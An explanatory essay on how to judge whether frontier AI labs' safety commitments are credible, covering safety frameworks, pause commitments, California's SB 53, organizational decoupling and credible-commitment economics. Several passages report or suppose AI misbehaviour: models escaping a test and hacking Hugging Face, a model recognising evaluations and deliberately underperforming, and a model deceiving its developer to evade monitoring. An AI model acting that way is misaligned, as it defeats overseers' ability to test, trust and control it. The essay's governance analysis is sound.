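# Judging whether AI labs' safety commitments are credible when they resist enforcement

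## What labs have promised and what resisting enforcement means

Frontier labs are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Since 2023, these three and several others have published promises about how they will handle severe risks from their models, such as help with making biological weapons, automated cyberattacks, or developers losing control of a model. The promises were voluntary at first, but some now have legal force in California and elsewhere. People disagree about how far to rely on these promises, because labs have at times contested what a promise required, changed its wording, or opposed laws that would have made it binding.

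### The safety framework

Most of the relevant promises are in safety frameworks, which are labs' published policies on how they test models for severe risks and what they do when they find them. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first framework that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve that existed by December 2025. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI calls its the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind calls its the Frontier Safety Framework.

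Labs' promises typically take an if-then form. OpenAI's framework, in the version that METR compared, sets capability thresholds for biology, which are levels of model ability that call for stronger safeguards. A model reaches the "High" threshold if it can give a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 already offered. OpenAI must then have suitable security controls around the model during development, and safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before release. The higher "Critical" threshold covers a model that could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat. For such a model, OpenAI promises safeguards during development too, whether or not it plans a release.

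The "does not go out" part is a pause commitment, a promise to stop training or releasing models if the required safeguards are not in place. Such commitments were common in late 2025 but not universal. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve frameworks and conditions for halting development in eight. Six had both. Cohere's had neither. (The count predates Anthropic's rewriting of its policy in February 2026.)

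Labs also differ a good deal in how much their wording commits them to. Under Meta's framework, the company would stop development if a model reached the critical threshold and Meta could not mitigate the risk. xAI's framework lists thresholds and procedures that the company "may utilize". Microsoft prefers qualitative thresholds because, it says, methods of assessing these risks are still immature and a company needs flexibility. That is a fair point about the science, but qualitative thresholds make compliance harder for outsiders to check. Under a voluntary framework, the lab's own staff decide whether a risk is "sufficiently" minimized. An outsider who suspects a breach would need to show that the safeguards fell short, and most of the evidence is inside the company.

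### From pledges to law

AI labs have now made several sets of safety promises. The oldest dates from July 2023, when the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. AGORA, an online archive of AI laws and policies, reproduces the full fact sheet as *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). It contains eight promises. The companies said they would test their systems before release, partly with independent experts, share information about risks, and protect unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. The other five promises covered vulnerability reporting, marks on AI-generated content, public reports on what systems can and cannot do, research on societal risks, and the use of AI on large social problems.

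That text contains no thresholds and no commitment to pause. The promise to test appears under a heading about making sure products are safe before the public gets them, yet a company could have tested a model, found a danger, reported it and released the model anyway without violating what it had signed.

Sixteen companies closed much of that gap with the commitments they made at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. In AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France, and to set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be "intolerable". If no mitigation could keep the risk below the threshold, the company would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". The British and South Korean governments announced this pause commitment, which had started as one lab's policy, on the industry's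 behalf.

The Seoul text also has weaknesses. Companies' approaches "may evolve", as long as they publish their reasons, and they may withhold information if releasing it would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the public benefit. No body checks compliance, and companies face no penalty for a breach. In December 2025, well after the French summit, METR's list of companies with a published framework included ten of the original sixteen signatories.

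The labs' own frameworks turn the general pledge into specific thresholds for specific dangers. Each lab can amend its own framework, and all twelve frameworks in METR's comparison include provisions for updates. Labs are still making new voluntary promises, most recently through the White House accord of September 2026. Companies had begun to adopt the accord's self-regulatory commitments by the time Duball published *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*.

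Law is the newest layer, and California's version is the one that matters most for what follows. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, in September 2025, and it has been in force since the start of 2026. Its main duties fall on "large frontier developers". These are companies that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) and that had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. According to the full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), such a company must:

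- publish a safety framework that covers, among other things, its capability thresholds, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors and the risks of using its models internally
- comply with that framework
- publish any material change to it within 30 days, with a justification
- publish, when it releases a new model, a summary of its risk assessments and their results
- report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury
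- make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or about its own compliance, with an exception for reasonable statements in good faith

The penalty depends on how severe the violation is and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. Only the state's Attorney General can sue to collect it.

The second duty on the list is the new one. A lab must now follow a framework it once followed by choice, though it still writes the framework itself. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) quotes Tyler Johnston, who founded a watchdog group called the Midas Project, as saying that "once you've set the rules, you have to follow through with it." SB 53 doesn't require the framework to include a pause commitment. The framework has to describe how the lab reviews its safeguards when it decides on a release, but a lab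 could describe a review that never blocks anything. A lab with a loose framework therefore has less to fear from the law than a lab with a strict one, which gives labs an awkward incentive to write loose frameworks.

The reporting duty is narrower than it first looks. A model that escapes its developer's control counts as a critical safety incident if it causes death or bodily injury. If nobody is hurt, the event has to qualify another way. For instance, it counts if the model deceived its developer to get around monitoring, did so outside a test designed to provoke that, and thereby showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. (Catastrophe here means more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.) An analysis from the California State Assembly records that, as the bill moved, legislators limited some incident categories to cases that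 result in actual harm and lowered the maximum penalty from $10 million. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have gone much further. SB 1047 would have required yearly independent audits and incident reports within 72 hours, with fines of up to 10 percent of the cost of a model's computing power for a first violation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

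A $1 million fine is about 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for the smallest company in the large-developer category, and a far smaller share for the biggest labs. Fines can accumulate over several violations, and a court judgment would also embarrass the company. Still, the sum alone probably would not keep a lab from releasing a model it badly wanted to release.

The case for such a light law rests on what the state does not know. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, explain that the companies hold much of the relevant technical expertise, so California lets them design their own practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies gain the power to check what they claim. They present the law as a way of producing evidence for later policy, and they think California still has to strengthen its capacity to assess that evidence.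 (One of the report's writers has since joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers OpenAI.)

New York and Illinois have also enacted frontier AI laws, as the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) sets out. Illinois adds a requirement for yearly independent audits, according to ABC7 Chicago's *Governor JB Pritzker signs AI bill into law* (2026). The European Union has its AI Act and an accompanying Code of Practice, whose signatories must define measurable tiers of risk.

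### Four forms of resistance

"Enforcement" here includes public pressure as well as legal action. Voluntary promises have no official enforcer, but journalists, watchdog groups, employees and the public can point to the text and ask a company to live up to it. California's Attorney General can enforce SB 53. A lab resists enforcement when it disputes what a promise requires, rewrites the promise, opposes a law that would bind it, or withholds what an enforcer needs to check it. A lab may do any of these for innocent reasons.

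People can easily disagree about what texts like the ones above mean. In September 2026 the Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing models without the risk ratings its framework called for, and OpenAI told Nolan and Forlini that it was "confident" in its compliance. Honest readers can differ over what "sufficiently minimize" requires, or over which of a lab's documents governs a given release. A lab can also wait to raise an ambiguity until doing so helps its case.

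A lab that rewrites its promise avoids arguing about what the promise meant. Anthropic did this in February 2026, when it dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. Rewriting is not in itself a breach, since the Seoul commitments and SB 53 both allow for changes to frameworks and call for published reasons when they happen. A framework that nobody could amend would soon refer to tests that no longer measure anything. Of the four forms of resistance, rewriting is the easiest to trace, because anyone who has kept the old version can compare it with the new one.

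Opposing a law usually breaks no promise. Lobbying against a law like SB 53 still counts as resisting enforcement, because the law mostly requires a lab to do what it has already said it will do. OpenAI opposed SB 53, then asked California to strengthen it in August 2026, after OpenAI's own models had escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). A lab that publishes a framework and then fights a duty to follow it should explain why. It may have a good reason, such as accepting a bill's aim but thinking its definitions are bad, or preferring one federal rule to a different rule in every state.

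Withholding information is the hardest form of resistance for outsiders to detect and perhaps the most damaging, since it removes the evidence people would use to judge the other three. When California sued OpenAI in November 2026, it accused the company of stonewalling state investigations, according to *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026). The accusation is not a court finding, and OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the Attorney General's office to share information (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). Some secrecy is legitimate, and SB 53 lets a company redact parts of its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The company must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing what the redaction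 protects, and keep the full version for five years.

### The problem of motive

Suppose a lab weakens its pause commitment and says that pausing alone would only let less careful developers take the lead. Its leaders may have long believed this, and they might hold to it even if the change lost them customers or staff. That would be principled disagreement, which means opposing a specific demand for reasons the lab would stand by even if doing so hurt it. Or the lab may have a nearly finished model that is about to cross a threshold, with safeguards months behind and a competitor's launch due. In that case the change is strategic backsliding, which means weakening or evading a promise because keeping it has become disadvantageous, whatever reason the lab gives. The lab could publish the same justification in both cases.

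OpenAI's change of position on SB 53 can be read in the same two ways. The Hugging Face incident may have persuaded the company that the law it had opposed was too weak. Or, with the law already in force and the incident in the news, asking for stricter rules may have become an easy way to look responsible. The sequence of events fits either explanation or a mixture of them. A mixture may be the most likely, since the company has thousands of employees who do not all want the same thing.

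Outsiders can judge a lab only by its documents and its conduct. The documents include successive versions of frameworks, the reports that accompany new models, letters to legislators and court filings. Conduct includes what a lab releases and when, what it delays, what it funds and what it hands over when a regulator asks. Outsiders have to infer motives from this evidence, which is hardest when motives matter most. A promise to pause has very little effect until a pause would be expensive, and by then the lab has a strong incentive to find faults in the promise, including real ones. Treating every such objection as bad faith gives labs a reason to promise less, but accepting every objection that sounds reasonable lets a lab abandon any commitment by publishing a plausible argument against it.

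## Why organizations' public policies separate from their practice

A lab's leaders can decide to break a promise, but a lab can also drift away from one without anyone deciding to. Sociologists call the result decoupling, a lasting gap between an organization's formal policies and what it does or achieves. They developed the idea by studying schools, hospitals and town councils. Because these gaps can open even when managers are honest, outsiders judging a lab should look at more than the people who run it.

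### Policies that exist for outsiders

*Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977), the founding paper on decoupling, argued that much formal structure serves to gain legitimacy rather than to coordinate work. Lawmakers, professions, funders and the public share ideas about what a proper organization has, such as a personnel department or a safety program. An organization that has these things gains legitimacy, which brings money and protects it when results disappoint, whether or not the structure improves the work. Meyer and Rowan call the shared ideas "myths" because people take them for granted without evidence that they work. The paper offered an explanation for why researchers kept finding rules that people broke and decisions that nobody carried out, when theorists in the 1970s assumed that organizations have departments, rules and procedures because these coordinate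 the work.

The structure that outsiders expect an organization to have often doesn't suit its work. Meyer and Rowan consider four responses and find a drawback in each. An organization can refuse the structure and lose the support that comes with it, or follow the rules rigidly and cut itself off from outsiders it needs to deal with. It can admit that the structure doesn't fit, which destroys the value of having one. It can promise reform, but that concedes the present arrangement is inadequate. The easier course is to keep the structure and separate daily work from it. Managers delegate the hard parts to professionals and don't look too closely. They let goals become vague and stop measuring results, as when a hospital tracks whether it treated its patients but tries to ignore how many it cured.

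Such an organization depends on what Meyer and Rowan call a "logic of confidence and good faith". People assume that their colleagues are doing their jobs properly, and they avoid awkward questions and overlook anomalies. Inspection threatens this confidence because it implies doubt and may uncover problems. Meyer and Rowan therefore predict that these organizations will keep inspection to a minimum or make it ceremonial. Accreditors, boards and government agencies often accept credentials at face value, since that makes for a steadier relationship than constant checking.

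Organizations can separate policy from practice without deceit. Meyer and Rowan describe confidence in such organizations as "in no way fraudulent", because people who believe in an organization also work hard behind the scenes to make things work. They take no position on whether decoupled organizations serve society well or badly.

Decoupling is less likely where outsiders can judge the output for themselves. Customers and governments can inspect every car, Meyer and Rowan point out, but they can't so easily discredit a high school graduate. A frontier lab is in both positions at once. Customers learn within days whether a new model writes good code. Nobody learns that fast whether its safeguards would stop a determined attacker from making a biological weapon, because such attacks are rare and may never come. On this theory, one would expect a lab to control its models' capabilities closely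 and their safety more loosely, even with the same managers in charge of both. (The 1977 paper offers propositions and illustrations, and leaves the testing to others.)

### Organized hypocrisy

Outsiders also want conflicting things. A company's investors want high profits, while its neighbors want jobs and clean air. Brunsson (1986), in *Organizing for Inconsistencies*, argues that organizations cope by producing talk, decisions and products that satisfy different groups. Brunsson calls this hypocrisy, and it is now known as organized hypocrisy.

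Brunsson's best example is a Swedish town he calls Runtown. Before an election, its leading politicians ranked 44 possible investments, put a new school at the top and campaigned on building it as soon as possible. A few weeks after the election, the same politicians ranked the school next to last. The following year's budget left out the school and included four other projects, of which the town carried out one, a new town hall. In under a year, the council had supported many groups' wishes in lists, speeches and budget lines, though it had money for only one project.

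The Runtown politicians did change what they said, but Brunsson stresses that an organization can be inconsistent even if every member is consistent. Separate departments produce the talk, the decisions and the products. In a frontier lab, the policy staff who write to legislators, the researchers who draft the safety framework and the managers who set launch dates may be different people. Even if each group means what it says, the lab can promise caution, adopt a strict framework and still ship on the date the sales team wanted.

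Organizations can also separate talk from action by doing them at different times. Runtown's council went through periods of open argument, when it made many decisions and carried out almost none, and periods of agreement, when things got built. A lab could likewise make its strictest commitments in a year when none of its models is near a capability threshold.

Brunsson suggests, more tentatively, that talk can make the opposite action easier. The most extensive nationalization of Swedish industry happened under a liberal government, which perhaps had less to fear from critics of socialism than a socialist government would have. If the same happens in AI, a lab's reputation for caution could help it move fast by reassuring people who would otherwise object. One Swedish example is thin support, but it is a reason not to assume that safety talk is even weak evidence of safe conduct.

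Brunsson also distinguishes implementation from legitimation. In implementation, leaders decide something and the staff are supposed to carry it out, which they often don't. In legitimation, the staff have already acted, or know what they want to do, and persuade the leaders to adopt a decision that describes it, so decision and action match perfectly. A safety framework that a lab has revised to describe its existing practice would match that practice in the same way, and it would constrain nobody. An outsider who finds that a lab follows its framework still needs to know whether the framework or the practice came first.

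### Two kinds of gap

Meyer and Rowan's successors mostly studied organizations that didn't carry out their own policies. Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, call this policy-practice decoupling and argue that another kind, means-ends decoupling, has become more common and more consequential. In means-ends decoupling, an organization carries out its policy, but the policy does not achieve its stated purpose.

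Suppose a lab promises in its framework that it will test whether each new model can help with biological weapons before releasing it. Then a competitor announces a launch, the testing team is short-staffed, and the lab releases its model relying on tests of an earlier version. Anyone who could see the test logs and the release date would find this policy-practice gap.

Means-ends decoupling occurs when an organization carries out its policy but the policy doesn't achieve its purpose. Suppose a lab runs every test in its safety framework on schedule and the model scores below the threshold. The model may have recognized the test and deliberately underperformed, or the questions may have little to do with what would slow down a real attacker. An auditor who compares the framework with the logs will find nothing wrong, because the lab ran the tests it promised. Its published report is accurate,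 but readers still don't know whether the model is dangerous.

*Decoupling revisited* (Bromley, Hwang and Powell, 2012) attributes unimplemented policies to a lack of will or capacity. It cites earlier studies which found that developing countries were less likely to implement national science policies, and that stock exchanges were more often decoupled if countries had set them up under coercion. The paper's own interviews covered a random sample of 200 charities in the San Francisco Bay Area, of which 93 had a strategic plan or were writing their first. Funders often required a plan, and the documents that directors called strategic plans varied widely. An outsider could therefore learn little about how a charity worked from the fact that it had a plan, and the same caution applies to the fact that a lab has a safety framework.

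Means-ends gaps tend to appear when outsiders press an organization to do what it has said, but can't easily see whether doing it helps. Bromley and Powell link the spread of these gaps to rising demands for accountability and transparency. They say the gaps make organizations more complex internally, keep them perpetually reforming themselves, and often divert resources from their core goals. For example, the sociologist Michael Power, whom Bromley and colleagues quote, saw the creation of special units to manage outside audits as a sign of decoupling. The audits take place, but the unit keeps them away from the main work.

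Making organizations comply more closely with a standard can make the standard less effective at achieving its goals. *Means versus Ends in Opaque Institutional Fields* (Wijen, 2014) describes this trade-off in voluntary sustainability standards, where cause and effect are hard to trace. AI testing has the same problem. A regulator who wants to check compliance will prefer a fixed test that every lab runs in the same way, but a fixed test goes out of date as models improve. A lab that chooses its own tests can update them as its models change, but outsiders then have less to check.

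Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, reaches a similar difficulty through political theory rather than decoupling research. Rost compares six ways of governing AI, from court oversight of sentencing software to frontier labs' voluntary commitments. With sentencing software, the main obstacle is trade secrecy, which forced disclosure would mostly remove. Rost argues that disclosure isn't enough for frontier models, because recent models detect evaluations and adjust their behavior, and even full access to a model's weights and training logs doesn't solve that.

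Rost made all the ratings alone and offers the patterns as hypotheses. The labs' commitments also combine the most capable systems in the sample with the weakest institutions, so the comparison can't show whether the problem is weak institutions or the models' own abilities. A law like SB 53 should help a good deal if the problem is weak institutions, but much less if it is the models' abilities, at least until testing methods improve.

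### Sincere people in decoupled organizations

Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012), in *Faking it or muddling through*, offer some of the best evidence that gaps between policy and practice can open without a plan. They studied how 17 multinationals carried out their corporate social responsibility policies, interviewing 169 executives and 190 outside stakeholders. They matched firms by industry and region to compare companies under similar outside pressure, and found that practice departed from policy in different ways and for different reasons. Where parts of a firm responded without company-wide coordination, some gaps were intentional and others emerged unplanned.

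Executives who deliberately let practice differ from policy had reason not to admit it in an interview, so the study may undercount deliberate gaps. The interviews with outsiders only partly correct for that. Still, if some gaps emerge unplanned, the sincerity of a lab's staff is poor evidence that the lab does what its framework requires. A safety researcher can be honest, hard-working and worried about catastrophe, and have no say over the launch date. A gap also doesn't prove that the people who wrote the promise were lying. Knowing who can stop a release, and whether anyone ever has, is more useful to an outsider than knowing how strongly the staff believe in the mission.

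### Firms that shape the rules that bind them

The legal sociologist Lauren Edelman showed that organizations help decide what the laws regulating them mean, which she called legal endogeneity. She studied American employers after the civil rights laws of the 1960s, which banned discrimination but left it unclear what an employer had to do to comply. On the advice of personnel managers and lawyers, employers set up equal-opportunity offices, written policies and internal grievance procedures. As these spread, people came to see them as compliance. Judges then began to treat their existence as evidence that an employer had obeyed the law, often without asking whether they worked.

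Safety frameworks have followed a similar route, from one lab's policy to an industry pledge to a legal duty in California. The employers Edelman studied had to shape a vague law by example, whereas SB 53 explicitly lets each lab write its own framework. Requiring labs to follow their frameworks targets policy-practice decoupling, but it does much less about a framework that a lab follows faithfully and that doesn't reduce the danger.

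Edelman's process could still fill in what the statute leaves open. SB 53 requires a summary of each risk assessment but doesn't specify how good the assessment must be. If every lab publishes a two-page summary, two pages will start to look like the standard, and an official who demands twenty will seem unreasonable. Christensen, Morsing and Thyssen (2021), in *Talk-action Dynamics*, describe companies doing something similar with voluntary commitments. Where the public knows little about a subject, some companies adopt terms like "accountability" or "transparency" early, hoping that their own understanding becomes the common one. An industry's early practices may be better than anything legislators would have written, but officials may stop asking whether they are.

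### When empty talk becomes binding

The same three scholars had argued in *CSR as Aspirational Talk* (2013) that a gap between an organization's words and conduct can stimulate improvement. By aspirational talk they mean self-descriptions that an organization's practice can't yet live up to. A company allowed to announce only what it already does will announce very little that critics can hold it to. Demanding perfect consistency from AI labs could similarly add to the incentive they already have under SB 53 to write loose frameworks.

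Some evidence supports this more hopeful view. In *Talking the Talk, Moral Entrapment, Creeping Commitment*, Haack, Schoeneborn and Wickert (2012) used interviews and public documents to study how people talked about the Equator Principles, a voluntary standard for banks that finance large projects such as dams and pipelines. Some people celebrated the standard's rapid spread, while others said it changed little in practice. Over time, both accounts gave way to a story of gradual commitment, in which the banks indirectly admitted the gap between the standard and their practice and talked themselves into corrective measures. Haack and colleagues call their evidence that hypocrisy is a passing phase "tentative". That seems right, because much of what they observed was talk, and a bank can describe its growing commitment without turning down any loans.

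Studies of recoupling, in which an organization brings its practice into line with a policy that had been mostly symbolic, come closer to observing conduct. The sociologist Tim Hallett spent time in an American elementary school where teachers had long been free from official accountability rules. A new principal began to enforce the rules, which caused turmoil because the teachers lost routines that had helped them make sense of their work. András Tilcsik studied a government agency in post-communist Europe that had adopted a formal budgeting method largely for show. It hired specialists to keep up appearances, but they believed in the method and put it into practice as their numbers and influence grew. A safety team that an AI lab hires for its public image may likewise want to do the safety work.

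Talk seems to become binding under fairly specific conditions. Christensen and colleagues emphasize publicity, arguing that a statement commits an organization more when a recognized spokesperson makes it openly, and when journalists, activists or employees can see the gap between words and conduct and keep asking about it. In *Timely hypocrisy*, they therefore study how organizations respond to charges of hypocrisy rather than who deserves them. Vague wording helps a company win support early on but gets in the way later, when people need to know what to do. The effect also wears off after enough grand statements, as audiences get bored and stop expecting the next one to matter. BP's slogan "Beyond Petroleum" brought parodies and more pressure to phase out fossil fuels, though such pressure falls well short of an actual phase-out.

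A law can bind a company more directly, as SB 53 does by requiring companies to follow the frameworks they publish. Even then, a lab that feels constrained by its commitments can either change its practice to match them or rewrite them. The research on aspirational talk covers changes in practice more than rewritten commitments.

Christensen and colleagues' defense of unfulfilled words fits some lab statements better than others. They treat a promise as the strongest form of commitment and avoid calling most corporate social responsibility (CSR) statements promises because the statements are too vague. A lab's hope that AI will benefit everyone is an aspiration, but a statement that it will not deploy a model above a certain level of risk is a promise. People may have relied on that promise when they took a job at the lab or argued against regulation. If the lab breaks it and then describes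 it as an aspiration, the lab is asking readers to judge it by a lower standard than the one it set.

### What the theory predicts for labs

Applied to frontier labs, these accounts suggest several things that an outsider could check:

- Labs' frameworks will resemble one another more than their practices do, because the frameworks answer to the same public expectations.
- Labs will publish policies more readily than they will admit inspectors.
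- Public reports will have more on what staff did, such as which tests they ran, than on how often the safeguards failed.
- Commitments will be firmest about distant dangers and will soften as models approach the relevant thresholds.
- Where a law punishes departures from a framework, text and practice will converge, often because the lab changes the text. Most of the remaining gap will be between means and ends.
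- Safety departments will grow and frameworks will go through one revision after another, without clear evidence that risk has fallen.
- Promises will change conduct most where employees or outsiders can check them and have some way to make a breach costly.

A careful and sincere lab would do some of these things too. It would revise its framework often because the science of testing is young, and it might soften a threshold it learned was badly set. So we can't use those predictions to tell principled disagreement from strategic backsliding. The prediction about inspection is more useful. A lab that believes its safeguards work has something to gain from letting a competent outsider test them and publish the results, provided the outsider protects real secrets, but Meyer and Rowan would expect it to decline anyway.

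## What makes a promise credible and a disagreement believable

A lab can sincerely promise to pause and later find that breaking the promise looks better than keeping it. Economists have studied this problem in governments since the 1970s, and work on bargaining and hiring suggests ways around it. That work also helps outsiders judge why a lab opposes a rule, because they, like an employer assessing a job applicant, have to infer something hidden from behavior that could have several causes.

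### Why a sincere promise can fail

Suppose a government doesn't want anyone to build houses on a flood plain, but would want to protect any houses that people did build there. It announces that it will never build dams. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, used a case like this to show how such a policy fails. People can work out that the government will protect the houses once they exist, so they build them, and the army's engineers then build dams and levees. The government makes a sensible choice at every stage, yet it ends up with houses it didn't want and pays to protect them.

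The formal argument needs only two periods. People's decisions in the first period depend partly on the policy they expect in the second, and the best overall plan takes that influence into account. By the second period, people have already made those decisions, so a policymaker who chooses again has no reason to consider that influence. The new choice will generally match the original plan only if the later policy had no effect on people's earlier decisions, or if those decisions made no difference to the outcome. Otherwise, the plan that was best at the start stops being best partway through, which economists call time inconsistency. Kydland and Prescott won the 2004 Nobel Prize in economics partly for this insight, which applies to tax rates and monetary policy as well as dams.

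This problem can arise without bad intentions, because nothing makes later policymakers care how expectations about their choices shaped earlier decisions. Stokey (2003) points out in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years* that nobody is surprised when a greedy despot governs badly, but Kydland and Prescott found the problem even in a society of identical households. Shortsightedness doesn't explain it either, because their policymaker considers the whole future at every step.

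A pause commitment has the same structure. When a lab makes one, researchers who worry about safety may take jobs there, legislators may hold off, and rivals may feel less need to hurry. The lab gets these benefits because people expect it to pause, and it has already had most of them by the time a model crosses a capability threshold. Leaders who then weigh what the lab would lose by pausing against the safety it would gain may honestly conclude that they should release the model. They still have a reputation to protect, though, since the lab will want to hire people and persuade legislators next year too.

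In Kydland and Prescott's argument, a policymaker can know the timing and size of every effect in advance and still abandon the plan. So the reason a lab gives for changing its mind matters. A lab that discovers its tests measured the wrong thing has learned something, but a lab that says rivals are racing ahead is describing a situation it could have foreseen when it made the promise.

Promises also fail because nobody can write a complete one. *Transaction Cost Economics* (Williamson, 2009) assumes that people have limited foresight, so every complex contract has gaps. Parties can usually work around the gaps, but they may abandon the spirit of cooperation when something unexpected happens and the stakes are high. For a lab, that would probably happen when a valuable launch depends on the meaning of an unclear sentence in its safety framework.

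### Giving up options and posting something of value

One remedy is to make breaking the promise unattractive or impossible in advance. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling (1956) imagines a buyer who would pay $20,000 for a house but wants the seller to believe that $16,000 is the limit. Saying so proves nothing, but the buyer could make an enforceable bet with a third party and forfeit $5,000 if the price goes above $16,000. Any higher price would then cost the buyer more than $21,000 in total, so $16,000 really would be the limit.

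Schelling points out that the seller could pay the third party a modest sum to cancel the bet. A commitment holds only as long as whoever can cancel it refuses to. For most pause commitments, that is the lab itself, because labs can amend their own frameworks.

Schelling also mentions the "right" to be sued, which textbooks list among the legal privileges of corporations. A company that couldn't be sued would struggle to borrow money or sign contracts, because nobody could hold it to its word. SB 53 similarly makes a lab's promise to follow its framework easier to believe, because California's Attorney General can sue if the lab breaks it. A lab that wants people to trust its promises therefore has some reason to welcome such a law, although it might reasonably fear one that punished honest mistakes.

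A promise is also more credible when its wording leaves little room for discretion and ties it to acts that others can see, even if the dividing line is somewhat arbitrary. Schelling gave this advice about threats, but it applies to promises as well. In 1950 the American agency in charge of Marshall Plan aid said it would give more to countries with sound policies and less to the rest. It had never set the base amounts, so nobody could have checked afterwards whether it had added or subtracted anything, which made its plan hard to believe. OpenAI's promise of safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" a risk is similarly hard to check, and so hard to believe.

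Precise promises are risky in a young science because the lab may be precise about the wrong thing. AI Lab Watch, a website that tracks labs' commitments, suggests conditional promises to handle uncertainty. A lab can commit to act if specified warning signs appear, or if it gets assurance that all other frontier labs will do the same, and it should explain how they could give that assurance. The second kind of promise contains an escape clause, which lets a lab relax a promise under stated conditions, such as a rival going ahead without safeguards. Any escape clause weakens a promise from the start, but one written in advance at least lets outsiders check whether the condition was met, which they can't do with an exception the lab thinks of later.

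A party can also post something valuable that it will lose if it breaks faith. Williamson (1983), in *Credible Commitments*, calls this a hostage and describes how businesses use hostages to support exchange. An AI lab could, for instance, deposit a large sum with an independent body and forfeit it if it released a model without the promised safeguards. The arrangement works only if the loss would really hurt and the holder would really keep the money. A holder that depends on the lab's goodwill might give it back. In practice, labs mostly post their reputations, and the public may not notice a breach or may forgive it. (Which penalties would work better is a matter for the later discussion of how to design commitments.)

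### Signals that an insincere lab would not send

A party that binds itself changes what it will want to do later, while a costly signal reveals what it wanted all along, because an insincere party wouldn't find the act worth imitating. The idea comes from *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973), which is about employers who can't see how productive an applicant will be. In its example, some applicants are worth 1 to an employer and others 2. Education doesn't make anyone more productive, but each unit takes the less productive group effort equivalent to 1 and the others effort equivalent to 0.5. Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. The less productive applicants would have to put in effort worth 1.5 to gain 1, so they don't bother. The others put in only 0.75 for the same gain, so they get the education. The employer can then tell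 the groups apart. If education took everyone the same effort, both groups would make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing.

CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, applied costly signals to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023). It describes four ways for a government or company to make a signal costly:

- tying hands, or making a public commitment that would be embarrassing to break
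- sunk costs, which the sender pays at the outset, such as building test facilities
- installment costs, which come later and continue, such as submitting to regular verification
- reducible costs, which the sender pays up front but can earn back, such as investing in models that are easier to interpret

The list helps identify possible signals of sincerity, but a large expense doesn't by itself show that a lab is sincere. A lab that builds a test facility may also use it to improve its products, and a cynical lab would build one too. Spence's stricter condition requires the act to be harder for a cynical lab than for a sincere one.

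An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose outsiders will trust a lab that delays a finished model to complete its safeguards, and this trust is worth 10 to any lab, in staff, customers and freedom from regulation. Every lab would lose 14 in revenue by delaying. A sincere lab values the added safety at 8, so its net loss is 6 before counting the value of trust, while an insincere lab loses the full 14.

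| | Sincere lab | Insincere lab |
|---|---|---|
| Value of being trusted | 10 | 10 |
| Cost of a costly delay | 6 | 14 |
| Net result of delaying | +4 | −4 |
| Cost of a cheap delay | 3 | 3 |
| Net result of delaying | +7 | +7 |

Only the sincere lab makes a delay that requires a large sacrifice, so outsiders are right to trust a lab that does. A delay that requires only a small sacrifice might involve a model that wasn't ready anyway. Each lab loses 3 by making the second kind of delay, so both delay and both gain 7, as long as outsiders keep rewarding them. Sensible outsiders would stop, because a delay that every lab would make doesn't show which of them is sincere.

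The costly delay also stops working as a signal if trust becomes valuable enough. If a stock offering or a government contract raised the value of trust from 10 to 20, the insincere lab would gain 6 by delaying. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) raises a version of this problem in studying how the United States might convince rival states that it wouldn't use powerful AI to destroy them. An aggressive state might behave well for years if it expected an enormous prize for doing so. The paper also notes that standard signaling models assume a country's intentions stay fixed, although its leaders can be replaced or change their minds. Both problems apply to labs. A delay in 2023 is weak evidence about a company that has since taken on new investors and now has much more at stake.

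Outsiders can also misread signals in more ordinary ways. CSET warns that companies may think about costs differently from governments, and that not every signal is intentional. In a case study of language models, CSET found that OpenAI's detailed report on GPT-4's risks did little to persuade people that the company was committed to safety, because the rush to compete after ChatGPT's release had made a stronger impression.

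### How much an objection reveals

When a lab opposes a safety bill, an outsider who has no idea whether the lab is principled or strategic can start from even odds, as if there were 100 labs of each kind. Bills often have real faults, so perhaps 60 of the principled labs would oppose this one, along with 80 of the strategic ones. (These figures are also invented.) Of the 140 opponents, 80 are strategic, so the probability that this lab is strategic rises only from 50 to 57 percent. It changes so little because opposition is common among both kinds.

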